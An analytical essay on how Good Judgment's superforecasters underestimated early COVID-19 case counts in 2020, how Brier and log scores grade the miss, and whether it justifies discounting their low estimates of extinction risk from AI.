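# Superforecasters' early COVID-19 forecasts and the case against deferring to them on AI

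## What the superforecasters predicted in February and March 2020

Superforecasters are people who ranked in roughly the top 1–2% for accuracy in a large forecasting tournament or on a large forecasting platform. The American company Good Judgment Inc. employs a panel of them and sells their probability estimates to businesses and governments. In February and March 2020, the panel considered it very unlikely that the World Health Organization (WHO) would report more than 200,000 COVID-19 cases by 20 March. WHO reported 234,073. Some critics cite this as evidence that forecasting from base rates, or how often similar events have happened before, fails when something grows exponentially. They conclude that superforecasters' low estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence deserve little deference. The strength of this argument depends first on what the panel forecast, on which dates,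 and by how much it missed.

### Who superforecasters are

The term "superforecaster" comes from a competition that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions about world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, recruited thousands of volunteers, scored each of them, and put the most accurate into separate groups. These were the top 1–2%, according to *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's announcement that it was paying the company Good Judgment for public forecasts of the pandemic. Since the competition, the company has also added to the superforecasters a handful of the best performers on Good Judgment Open, its public website.

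Anyone can forecast on Good Judgment Open, and its crowd forecast is separate from the superforecasters'. The superforecasters work in a closed online community, where they share ideas and the company combines their probabilities for paying clients.

The tournaments gave good reason to trust superforecasters on questions like those in the tournaments. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular participants looking 100 days ahead, but cautions that this would not necessarily hold for a different kind of question.

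### Brier and log scores

Good Judgment grades forecasts with the Brier score. For each possible answer, take the probability the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if the answer came true and 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the sum over all answers:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 100% on a wrong answer scores 2. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022), which reviews some of the company's later pandemic forecasts, counts a score below 0.1 as highly accurate, 0.2 to 0.6 as a grey zone of uncertainty, and anything above 0.6 as confidence in the wrong outcome.

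The log score uses only the probability of the answer that came true:

Log penalty = −ln(p)

The log score is 0 for a forecaster who gave the right answer 100%, and it has no upper limit. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares it with the Brier score using an example in which two people each give Brazil a 50% chance of winning a football match. The first puts the remaining 50% on a draw, and the second puts 30% on a draw and 20% on a loss. If Brazil wins, they get the same log score, but the second gets a better Brier score because the probability they put on the wrong outcomes was more spread out. Someone who put 100% on a draw would get the worst possible Brier score, which is finite, and an infinite log penalty.

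The choice of scoring rule matters a good deal for rare events. If a forecaster gives 3% to an event that happens and 97% to a single wrong answer, the Brier score is 1.88. A forecast of 0.1% would have scored just under 2.00, which is hardly any worse, but the log penalty would have nearly doubled, from 3.5 to 6.9.

### The question and the dated forecasts

The public version of the question, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), opened on 28 January, when WHO's count stood at 2,798. It asked for the total that WHO would have reported as of 20 March, and it offered five answers:

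- less than 10,000
- 10,000 to 25,000
- more than 25,000 but less than 100,000
- 100,000 to 200,000
- more than 200,000

On 20 February the superforecasters gave the top range, more than 200,000, a 3% probability. This figure is second-hand, from the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *New blog* and Scott Alexander's April 2020 essay on Slate Star Codex, *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*. According to the Winton Centre, the panel had seen no reason to change it two weeks later. That fits the next dated figures, from *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a bulletin in which the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group published the panel's answers to its clients' questions. The probability of 100,000 to 200,000 peaked at 96% in early March. By 13 March it had fallen to 86%, and the probability of more than 200,000 had risen to 13%. Eurasia Group attributed that rise to the WHO's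 declaration of a pandemic two days earlier.

WHO's case count passed 200,000 in its 19 March report, which gave a total of 209,839 and noted that the second 100,000 cases had taken only 12 days. The 20 March report gave 234,073, but it covered cases only through 19 March. If "as of 20 March" includes cases from that day, the relevant figure is the 266,073 in WHO's next report. Both figures fall in the top range.

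The question's summary doesn't include a comparable series of dated probabilities for the public crowd. It gives only the crowd's final forecast, which put 100% on the right answer when WHO had already settled the matter. Good Judgment Open ranks participants by relative Brier score, which is their own score minus the crowd's median score, and the best of the 831 forecasters beat the crowd by 0.39. Because a Brier score can't be below zero, the crowd's median score must have averaged at least 0.39 over the days that counted. The public was therefore some way off too, though the figure doesn't show on which dates or in which direction.

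### The arithmetic of 12 March

Eurasia Group's 13 March bulletin cited WHO's total of 125,288 cases for 12 March, about 7,000 more than the day before. It projected that "at this rate" the total would reach around 190,000 by 20 March, but didn't show the calculation. Adding 7,000 cases a day for eight days would bring the total to about 181,000. Reaching 190,000 would take about 8,100 a day.

An epidemic doesn't add a constant number of cases each day, because new cases depend on how many people are already infectious. The same day's rise was about 5.9%, which compounded over eight days gives 125,288 × 1.059⁸, or roughly 198,000 cases. That is 17,000 more than a constant daily number gives, and within about 1% of the 200,000 threshold. A forecaster who had done this calculation and knew that testing was expanding could hardly have put the chance of passing 200,000 as low as 13%. The bulletin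 itself warned that wider spread and more testing "easily could" carry the total past the threshold.

Yet 198,000 was still too low, and the reason lies in how the total was made up.

### Two epidemics in one total

On 20 February, the day of the 3% forecast, WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) listed 75,748 cases, 74,675 of them in China. China had added 399 that day, about half a percent. Its count might even shrink, since China had just dropped the category of "clinically diagnosed" cases and WHO expected laboratory tests to rule some of them out. The rest of the world had 1,073 cases, 1.4% of the total, and more than half of those were on one quarantined cruise ship, the *Diamond Princess*. But the count outside China had risen by 149 that day, or 16%, and had been only 447 a week earlier.

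The worldwide total appeared to be leveling off. The table separates China from the rest of the world. For each day listed, the last column projects the total to 20 March by compounding that day's growth rate outside China and adding China's count from the same day.

| Report | China (new) | Elsewhere (new) | Daily growth elsewhere | Total implied for 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 20 February | 74,675 (399) | 1,073 (149) | 16% | 157,000 |
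| WHO, 26 February | 78,191 (412) | 2,918 (459) | 19% | 228,000 |
| WHO, 12 March | 80,981 (26) | 44,279 (6,915) | 18.5% | 253,000 |
| WHO, 13 March | 80,991 (11) | 51,767 (7,488) | 17% | 236,000 |
| WHO, 20 March (outcome) | 81,300 | 152,773 | | 234,073 |

The superforecasters' forecast in the first row is more defensible than their critics might expect. On 20 February, even someone who projected cases outside China separately, at a compound growth rate, would have landed in the range the panel favoured. But 3% was too low a probability for the range above. Over 29 days, daily growth of 19% instead of 16% doubles the number of cases outside China, from about 82,000 to 167,000, and takes the total well past 200,000. Nobody in February knew the growth rate to within three percentage points, because the estimate had to come from about a thousand cases, including those on a cruise ship.

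The forecasts in the later rows are harder to excuse. By 26 February new cases outside China outnumbered those inside it, and the same calculation gave a total above 200,000. Yet the panel's confidence in the lower range peaked at 96% after that date. On 12 March the total could stay under the threshold only if growth outside China fell at once from 18.5% a day to an average of about 13%. That was possible, since China had almost stopped its own epidemic and South Korea, with 7,869 cases, had added only 114 that day. But the forecast depended on a sharp slowdown across Europe and the United States within a week, and 86% was a high probability to give that.

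### Scoring the miss

Reports of the 20 February forecast give only the 3%. If the remaining 97% was all on the range below, as the early-March figures suggest, the Brier score for that day is 0.97² + 0.97² = 1.88, close to the worst possible score of 2, and the log penalty is 3.5. The 13 March forecast scores somewhat better, at 1.50 and 2.0. Giving each of the five ranges 20% would have scored 0.80 and 1.6, better than the panel on both dates by both measures. These scores are for single days, whereas Good Judgment scores a question over its whole life, which here would have included the last days before the answer was known.

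The plain Brier score doesn't measure how close a wrong answer is to the right one, so here a guess of 100,000 to 200,000 scores no better than "less than 10,000". scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the manual of a software package for grading forecasts, notes that one could argue for taking distance into account when the categories have an order. Good Judgment has a rule that does this. For each boundary between ranges, it scores the forecast on whether the true answer lies above or below, then averages the scores. The five ranges here have four boundaries. The panel was right about the lowest three, scoring 0 on each, and badly wrong about the last, scoring 1.88, for an average of 0.47.

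That would move the forecast out of the band for confident error and into the grey zone. It would also reverse the comparison with the know-nothing forecaster, who spreads probability evenly and scores 0.60 under the same rule. Good Judgment Open's page for the question doesn't show which rule applied, so the official score could have been severe or fairly mild. The log penalty on the ranges as given stays at 3.5.

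Both verdicts have some basis. The forecast was fairly close to the final total, which was 17% above the top of the favoured range. WHO's count was still below 200,000 on 18 March, so the panel would have been right if the question had closed two days earlier. But the panel was too confident, because a probability of 97% left almost no room for an outcome that a small change in the growth rate would produce.

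The forecast was close enough that it could also pass for a success. In *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, published in *Time* in June 2020, Law (2020) reported that in early February the panel had predicted between 100,000 and 200,000 cases by 20 March, and that the world "hit the 200,000 mark one day earlier". The total had therefore passed the top of the range by 20 March, but Law presented the forecast as part of a record of success. Good Judgment proudly quoted the "eerily accurate" line in its 2022 review. Law's reading does have some merit. China had reported only about 24,000 cases in the first days of February, according to a 6 February article quoted by Slate Star Codex, so a forecast of 100,000 or more meant expecting at least a fourfold rise in six weeks.

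### Other early questions

Whoever set the answer ranges for a question on deaths plainly did not have a global pandemic in mind, so the forecast looks at first like a much larger underestimate. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) opened on 21 February, when WHO had reported about 2,000 deaths. Forecasters had to estimate the number by 1 June, and the highest available answer was "more than 5,500". The count passed that by 15 March, eleven weeks early, and WHO had recorded 36,405 deaths by the end of March.

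The forecasters may have done better than the people who wrote the question. The leading participants all scored exactly 0.047 better than the crowd, as we would expect if they had earned a perfect score by putting all their probability on the top range from the first day. In that case the crowd's own score was about 0.047, which is very good by Good Judgment's standards, and most participants must have expected more than 5,500 deaths almost from the start. These forecasts again came from the public crowd, so they are weak evidence about the paid panel.

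Good Judgment Open's *When will total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19) in California reach 25* (2020) opened on the same day, when the state had eight cases. The latest answer option was "not before 1 June", and California reached 25 by 4 March. The best forecaster beat the crowd by 0.36, so the typical participant was probably too slow to expect this.

Good Judgment's *Will coronavirus cause a US recession in 2020* records that the superforecasters raised their probability of a US recession from 18% in January to 36% in March. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, later placed the start of one in February 2020. The panel had again given the actual outcome less than even odds, but its 36% expressed much more uncertainty than the 3% on case numbers.

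## Whether the miss shows a fault in the method

The critics blame the miss on base rates, which they consider a poor guide to anything that doubles every few days. David Manheim, a superforecaster who had worked on pandemic preparedness for years, gave a similar explanation in a 2020 review of his own COVID-19 mistakes. He wrote that he had underestimated the pandemic for too long because he was "slow to move from the base-rate". He also concluded that superforecasting was worse than he had hoped at noticing rare events early.

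Manheim didn't recommend giving up base rates, because he thought that staying close to them was right most of the time. He didn't know how to fix the problem, since following every new event closely takes too much effort. He also wasn't forecasting the case count himself. He relied on Good Judgment's figures because he assumed that a pooled forecast would beat any individual's, and he listed this among his mistakes. His review is therefore evidence that he went wrong by relying on base rates and deferring to the panel, but it is limited evidence about the panel itself and doesn't show how the panel arrived at 3%.

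### Which base rate

A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster counts as similar. Someone who thought of SARS, Ebola and Zika in January 2020 would have expected another outbreak that faded before it went global. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who studies catastrophic risks, chose different cases in the Future of Life Institute's *On Superforecasting with Robert de Neufville* (2020). He pointed to the Spanish flu and the Asian flu, and said something like COVID-19 happens in almost every person's lifetime.

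The panel expected a good deal of growth and still underestimated it. If the epidemic had died out in February, the total would have stayed below 100,000. The panel favoured the range above that, and had done so since early February if Time dated the forecast correctly, so its forecast doesn't fit very well with the idea that it had the faded outbreaks in mind.

The 13 March bulletin's projection of 190,000 cases fits straight-line extrapolation better than compound growth. It was much closer to the total that a constant number of new cases a day outside China would give. De Neufville said that people are "terrible at thinking about exponential growth", and that this was true "to some extent" of superforecasters too, who had argued about it on their private platform. He said the good forecasters fitted an exponential curve and needed to know little else about the disease to forecast a single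 week ahead.

Fitting a curve in this way is a kind of outside view, because it forecasts from the record of what has happened rather than from a theory of how the virus spreads. On 26 March, in Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020), Philip Tetlock said that simple extrapolation was proving hard to beat in a small COVID-19 forecasting tournament he was running, and that the skill lay in knowing when to change the trend. If the panel extrapolated the number of new cases per day when it should have extrapolated the growth rate, it used the wrong record. That would be a serious mistake, but it wouldn't show that forecasting from past records fails whenever something grows exponentially.

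Extrapolating exponential growth can also produce large errors. Scott Alexander recalled on Slate Star Codex that during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned of up to a million cases, and there were about 30,000. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) cites a review of published Ebola forecasts in which only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven "best case" scenarios were too pessimistic. A forecaster who was slow to move away from the base rate would have done well in 2014, so Manheim could call this habit usually right and still regret it.

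### Data, effort, scoring and pooling

The panel was forecasting reported cases, which depended on who got tested and on what WHO decided to count. On 17 February Good Judgment Open added a note to the public question because WHO had started including cases that doctors diagnosed without a laboratory test. Most infections went unreported, and nobody knew how many. This uncertainty helps explain the miss, but it's a poor excuse for giving the top range only 3%. A sudden expansion in testing could make the total jump even if the virus spread no faster, so the panel had more reason to give that range a higher probability.

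Lack of effort may also have contributed. One commenter on Manheim's review wrote that to beat the base rate, someone has to do the "expensive updates". De Neufville described his own work for Good Judgment as a side gig. The 831 people who answered the public question made 3,268 forecasts in 52 days, or about one each every two weeks. From late February, the count outside China was doubling about every four days. The panel's forecast counts aren't public, and its members may have updated more often, but its forecast also stayed at 3% for two weeks. Manheim suggested paying large rewards to people who break from the consensus early and prove right, since ordinary scores give little credit for being a day ahead.

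Another commenter proposed training forecasters with the log score instead of the Brier score. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, so the Brier score gave them no incentive to say 3% while believing 10%. But it gave them less incentive than the log score would have to find out which number was right. If the true chance is 10% and a forecaster says 3%, the average Brier penalty is 0.0098, the same as for saying 50% when the true chance is 57%. Under the log score, the average penalty is 0.053 for the first error and 0.0098 for the second, so the log score penalizes the error about the rare event more than five times as heavily. De Neufville mentioned that the panel's platform accepted only whole percentages, and that he rounded anything below half a percent down to zero. Under the log score, a forecast of zero gets an infinite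 penalty if the event happens.

The way Good Judgment combines forecasts could have made the overconfidence worse. De Neufville said that the company's figure is roughly the median of the individual forecasts, which an algorithm then "extremizes", or pushes towards 0% or 100%. Tetlock explained that if people who usually disagree all lean the same way, their average is probably too cautious. Extremizing works when the forecasters have different information, but if they are all reading the same WHO reports and making the same mistake, it makes the combined forecast more confident with no more evidence behind it. The company keeps its formula private, but a common method multiplies the log odds by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, a forecast of 10% becomes 3.6%.

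A median also hides a worried minority. If seven forecasters say 2% and three say 30%, the median is 2% and the average is 10.4%. The commenter who favoured the log score knew superforecasters who were much gloomier than Good Judgment's median. In this commenter's view, the median showed only that more than half of a particular group had been far too optimistic. That is a fair objection to Manheim's verdict on superforecasting in general, but it's less help to anyone deciding whether to trust the panel, because clients and the public see the panel's combined figure.

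### Bad luck

The method may have worked properly and the panel may have been unlucky. De Neufville said of rare events in general that "you basically can infer almost nothing from an n of 1", meaning a single case. His example was his own 97% forecast that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 US election. He had made more than thirty forecasts at 97%, and that was the only one to fail.

A single case still carries some information. Suppose either the panel's 3% was right or the true chance was 30%. The outcome was ten times as likely if the true chance was 30%, so its occurrence multiplies the odds in favour of that figure by ten. Someone who had given the 30% figure a 1-in-20 chance of being right should now give it about 1 in 3. A low starting chance like that would be reasonable, because trained teams' confidence in the original tournament exceeded their accuracy by only about one percentage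 point.

This calculation assumes that we chose the forecast before knowing how it turned out. If a panel makes 40 independent forecasts of 3%, and every one of them is perfectly judged, the chance that at least one event happens is

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 70%

A critic who looks through the 40 forecasts for a failure will probably find one even if the stated chances were right, and would almost certainly find one if the true chances were all 30%. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds that the true chances were 30% by only about 1.4, instead of ten.

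Good Judgment says its panel answered more than 40 questions about COVID-19, many with several possible answers, so there were many chances for an outcome it had given a 3% probability to happen. But the questions weren't independent, because one misjudgment about the virus could spoil several forecasts. This question was also one of the most direct early ones about how large the epidemic would become, and *Time* chose it as an example of success. A failed forecast is stronger evidence against the method when people would have cited it whichever way it turned out. The right multiplier is somewhere between 1.4 and ten, but it can't be determined exactly.

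De Neufville's own record shows that it takes many forecasts to settle such a question. If he made 33 forecasts at 97%, he should expect about one failure, and the chance of exactly one is 37%. A forecaster who was right only 90% of the time would still have an 11% chance of exactly one failure. His record therefore favors 97% accuracy over 90% by only a little more than three to one.

De Neufville didn't use luck to excuse his Clinton forecast, either. He called it a bad forecast in hindsight, because the election analyst Nate Silver had given Donald Trump better odds for the right reason, which was that polls in similar states could all be wrong in the same direction. De Neufville was judging his forecast by the evidence available when he made it, and we can judge the panel's the same way.

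### Growing confidence in early March

Bad luck is a reasonable defence of the 20 February forecast, because the result depended on a growth rate that nobody could yet measure well. It is a much weaker defence of the early March forecasts. Evidence usually builds up before an unlikely event happens, so a good forecaster's probability should tend to rise. The panel's probability stayed where it was for two weeks, while its confidence in the range below climbed to 96%.

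The approaching deadline excuses part of this. With fewer days left for the total to grow, a forecaster could reasonably become more certain that it would stay under 200,000 if growth was slowing. But growth wasn't slowing outside China, where WHO's public daily reports showed the count rising fifteenfold between 26 February and 12 March, or about 20% a day. The Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid* treats the 3% as a case of overconfidence. That fits the unchanged forecast in March better than the original one in February.

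Even so, the March figures don't show that relying on base rates caused the miss. The panel would have produced the same figures if it had been slow to move from its starting point, extrapolated in a straight line, or revisited the question too rarely. The probabilities alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but the forecasters' written comments from those weeks could help.

### How others did at the time

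Specialists in infectious disease also guessed too low. Each week from mid-February, McAndrew and Reich surveyed 15 to 22 researchers who model epidemics (*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022). At the start of each week, the experts gave the smallest, most likely and largest number of US cases they expected by Sunday. In the first four surveys, the median of their pooled forecast was on average 51% too low, even though they were forecasting less than a week ahead. In the first five, the typical expert did worse than an imaginary "unskilled forecaster" who spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers any expert gave.

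But the experts' combined forecast, unlike the panel's, preserved the gloomy views, because McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' whole probability distributions. Its 90% range contained the true number in all thirteen weeks. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, it put the chance of more than 250,000 US deaths by the end of the year at about 45%. The toll was 336,802. The ranges may have been too wide, since a perfect 90% range should miss about one time in ten, but they gave better warning than a narrow range that missed the true number. The experts' questions were about the United States, where cases were growing from a much smaller base than the world total, so their errors can't be compared directly with the superforecasters'.

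Overconfidence was common among people who had not taken part in forecasting tournaments. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 members of the public how many people in the UK would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The median answers were 30,000 from the experts and 20,000 from the public, and the official count was 75,346. Each person also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure, but only 36% of the experts' ranges and 10% of the public's did.

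Metaculus, a public forecasting website, would be a useful comparison because its users also make probability forecasts and receive scores. But it joined the expert surveys only in April, for the tenth survey, which was too late to show whether its users would have done better in the crucial weeks.

Scott Alexander thought that the scale of the pandemic had been hard for anyone to predict, because the best predictive institutions, the superforecasters and the stock market, both missed it. The market, he wrote, reached a record high on 12 February and didn't start to plummet until mid-March. Their shared failure is some evidence that the problem was difficult, but many people can make the same avoidable mistake. Investors were also forecasting company profits rather than WHO's case count, and they reacted earlier than the panel. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about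 7.5% between 14 and 25 February, while the panel's forecast stayed at 3%.

Alexander mainly criticized how people acted. He argued that even a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic justified strong precautions, and that journalists and officials had wrongly waited for proof. He admired the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who had warned about Ebola in 2014 and the coronavirus in February 2020, because she prepared for disasters before she could be sure of them. But his advice depends on forecasters giving dangerous possibilities enough weight. Someone who took the panel's 3% as a measure of the danger would have had much less reason to act than someone who heard 10% or 20%, so better decisions could not have made up for an overconfident forecast as easily as for an uncertain one.

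Members of LessWrong, an online forum about improving one's reasoning, have often claimed that their community saw the pandemic coming early. If they are right, careful amateurs may have beaten the superforecasters. Manheim, who posted there, thought most of the community had recognised the danger before he did. A later critic compared the dates and called the claim a myth. The forum's best-known call to prepare appeared on 28 February, three days after the CDC told Americans to expect severe disruption. *The New York Times* had reported on 2 February that many leading experts thought a pandemic likely.

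In reply, a defender pointed out that Dominic Cummings, then a senior adviser to the British prime minister, credited the community with convincing him that the UK had to change its policy. The critic's side answered that this shows what Cummings was reading, not who was first. The dates support the critic, at least on public warnings. Whoever was first, the dispute can't show that the forum's members would have forecast the number better, because a call to stock up on food doesn't give a probability that WHO's count will pass 200,000.

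### Good Judgment's later record

In its 2022 review, Good Judgment reported much better results from later in the pandemic. On eight of the nine questions it examined about the return to normal life, the superforecasters scored below 0.2, which the company counts as accurate. Their best forecasts were of when New York City's schools would resume teaching in person and when professional baseball or American football would return, with a near-perfect 0.007 on each. Their worst, at 0.298, was of when German football fans could go back to Bundesliga matches. In August 2020 they gave a lot of weight to Chancellor Angela Merkel's statement that fans would stay out, but clubs admitted some in September.

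These results are good evidence that the panel could still forecast well during a pandemic, but much weaker evidence that it had learned to handle exponential growth. The first of the nine questions opened on 24 April 2020, when the world already knew how serious the virus was. Six depended mainly on what governments, schools and businesses would decide. The forecasters considered Disney's finances and Florida's relaxed attitude to restrictions, for example, when predicting the reopening of Disney World. The other three concerned airport traffic, which doesn't grow exponentially.

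Good Judgment also chose the questions itself. Its panel answered more than 40, including some on cases, hospital admissions and deaths, but the review gives no scores for the questions on those three topics. It compares the panel's forecasts with predictions by journalists and officials, and gives no scores for rival forecasters on the same questions.

The panel had at least one success on the epidemic itself. Built In's *How the Good Judgment Project's Superforecasters Use Data to Make Predictions* describes a question on how many people would die of COVID-19 in California by 30 June 2020. The superforecasters settled early on the correct range, and the state recorded 6,082 deaths. But they had only five ranges to choose from, and the correct one was more than 15,000 deaths wide.

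## The argument from the pandemic to AI

To get from the COVID-19 miss to a conclusion about AI, a critic needs an argument with several steps:

1. In early 2020 the superforecasters badly underestimated something that was growing exponentially.
2. They did so because of the way they forecast.
3. AI progress, or the danger from AI, resembles the epidemic in whatever respect caused the miss.
4. Their estimates about AI therefore deserve little deference.

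Deferring to people means moving your own probability towards theirs because they hold it, without judging their reasons. The superforecasters' early COVID-19 forecasts were wrong, but the evidence that their method was to blame is mixed. To extend the criticism to AI, someone who blames the method still has to show that AI is like an epidemic.

### The estimates in dispute

The estimates that people are usually asked to defer to come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast various catastrophes, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. Their median estimates for 2100 were far apart:

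| Probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the AI row are AI specialists. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if the world's population fell below 5,000. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

Nobody can score these forecasts until 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting what other participants would say. Their *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says they are testing whether skill at this is an early sign of reliability. The superforecasters predicted other participants' answers better than the experts did, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Anyone who defers to the 0.38% forecast is therefore relying on the superforecasters'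 record on other kinds of question.

### Who makes the argument

The four steps are a reconstruction, because critics tend to make only part of the argument, in a forum post or a comment.

In the pandemic's early months, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum came close to making the full argument. The commenter was "unimpressed" by the superforecasters' published reasoning about COVID-19, some of which took China's low death toll as the default for other countries. The comment described the pandemic as an unusual problem with fast exponential growth, unlike most questions on which superforecasters excel, and gave this as a reason to doubt them on global catastrophes. The commenter didn't mention AI, and cited the quality of the reasoning as evidence rather than the forecast of 200,000 cases.

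J Bostock's *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts* (October 2025) discusses AI but not COVID-19. Bostock criticises people who list the ways something could happen, reject each one and conclude that it won't happen. According to Bostock, the superforecasters considered pandemics, nuclear war and chemical weapons, decided that AI probably couldn't kill everyone with any of them, and overlooked possibilities such as AI-run industry heating the atmosphere to 150°C. A commenter replied that this mistake was common among superforecasters on other subjects too, including COVID-19 "early on".

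The commenter gave no example, and the case-count question would not be a good one. Its five answer options covered every possible total, so nobody had to think of "more than 200,000" themselves. The panel considered that outcome but gave it too low a probability.

A tournament participant also disputed Bostock's account of the AI forecasts, writing that most superforecasters never got as far as comparing weapons, because they couldn't see how AI would become powerful enough for the question to matter. If so, their low estimates depended heavily on how far they expected AI to advance, which makes the comparison with an epidemic more relevant.

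Eli Lifland cited a later COVID-19 forecast when arguing that his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, was better than the superforecasters, probably especially on AI. During the Delta wave of 2021, the superforecasters gave a 14% chance that the seven-day median of new US cases would pass 140,000 a day, and a 2% chance that it would pass 210,000. The median peaked at about 150,000. Lifland called this weak evidence, though he thought the 2% was far too low. He put more weight on results from the forecasting platform INFER, where he and two colleagues held three of the top four places and no superforecaster had done better.

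Lukas Gloor replied that it's fairly easy to find bad forecasts by any elite group if you look only at cases where its consensus was obviously wrong. A proper comparison would use questions chosen in advance. But Gloor had also found the Delta question easy at the time, and was 98% confident that cases would pass 100,000 in a single day. Lifland answered that this made the superforecasters look worse, and Gloor agreed.

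An event with a 14% chance happens about one time in seven, so the Delta result proves little by itself. It matters more as a second underestimate of a growing epidemic, made when people already knew how fast the virus could spread. But Lifland was comparing the general skill of two groups, so his argument doesn't depend on AI resembling an epidemic.

### Epidemics and AI progress

Most people understand how an epidemic grows. Infected people infect others, and growth slows when people keep apart or when too few are left to infect. Forecasters could also fit a curve to WHO's daily counts and check it against the next day's count.

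AI forecasters have less information to extrapolate from than pandemic forecasters did. Computing power and scores on particular tests follow trends, but people disagree about which of these, if any, measures progress towards AI that could do all human work. Nobody knows the upper limit on that progress, either. The most important forecasts look decades ahead, whereas Robert de Neufville told the Future of Life Institute that superforecasters had proved their skill only up to about two years ahead.

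Some of the superforecasters' reasoning about AI resembles their reasoning in March 2020, in that both times they expected a trend to break. The panel's 2020 forecast could be right only if growth outside China slowed sharply within a week. In the XPT, the participants who expected slow progress argued that current methods would stop producing gains and that AI would need new breakthroughs. They also pointed to earlier failed predictions of human-level AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many of the others suspected recent progress was just more hype.

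That was a more reasonable bet over decades than over a week, because trends have far more time to break. But if the trend holds, some mistakes matter less because growth is exponential. Suppose the relevant measure of AI doubles every year, and a forecaster overestimates the amount needed for human-level AI by a factor of ten. The forecast will be only about 3.3 years late, because log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3. A forecaster who projects the same measure in a straight line could be late by decades.

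De Neufville raised this possibility about himself. He thought the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected technology to advance too quickly, but added that "maybe that's my own inability to handle exponential change". The pandemic gives some reason to suspect that superforecasters' AI timelines are too long, but it can't show by how many years. Their forecasts of AI itself are more direct evidence.

### From timelines to extinction

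Extinction happens once or not at all, so a forecaster can't underestimate its probability by extrapolating linearly from a rising count. Many of the reasons XPT participants gave for low estimates did not concern growth. They argued that killing people in remote places would be extremely difficult, that AI would have little reason to try, and that armies would resist.

The organisers' follow-up survey helps to show how much of the disagreement came from timelines. In it, they asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among about 20 AI experts. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

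The comparison is rough, because the first figure in each pair covers extinction from AI and the second covers extinction from any cause. It also doesn't show what the superforecasters would say if AGI arrived much earlier than 2070. Their median rose to 3% for extinction by 2200, so they might consider an early arrival more dangerous. But on these figures, even if the pandemic argument persuaded them that AGI was coming by 2070, most of their disagreement with the experts about risk would remain.

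A broader version of the argument is that superforecasters are slow to expect anything unprecedented, whether or not it involves exponential growth. De Neufville said that things usually stay much as they are, but doubted that this rule was very useful for rare and unprecedented events. He noted that an AI catastrophe has no base rate because it has never happened.

In *Are very low P(Doom) estimates epistemically justifiable*, a LessWrong debate about the probability of an AI catastrophe, the critic argues that forecasters who ignore rare disasters get slightly better scores until one happens, so success in the short term could be a sign of failure in the long term. The other participant replies that practised forecasters would then have to be worse at long-range questions than people with no practice, which seems implausible.

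The reward for ignoring disasters is tiny, which supports the reply. If a forecaster says 0% instead of 1% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score improves by only 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002. A gain that small could hardly decide who becomes a superforecaster. But it also means that tournaments do little to identify people who are good at telling a 1% risk from a negligible one.

### Taleb's attack and Tetlock's defence

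The statistician and former options trader Nassim Taleb has long argued that tournaments are the wrong way to study rare disasters. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, used the pandemic as their main example. A quantity is fat-tailed if extreme cases are common enough to dominate the total. For large values, the probability of exceeding x falls roughly as

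P(X > x) = (L/x)^α

where L sets the scale and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite. Taleb and colleagues put pandemic deaths in this category.

Exponential growth can turn ordinary uncertainty into such a tail. Suppose an epidemic multiplies by eʳ over some period, and the chance that r exceeds s is e^(−λs). Then the chance that the epidemic multiplies by more than x is x^(−λ), which is a fat tail with α = λ. Small errors in estimating r therefore become enormous errors in the predicted size of the epidemic. The panel faced a mild version of this problem in February 2020.

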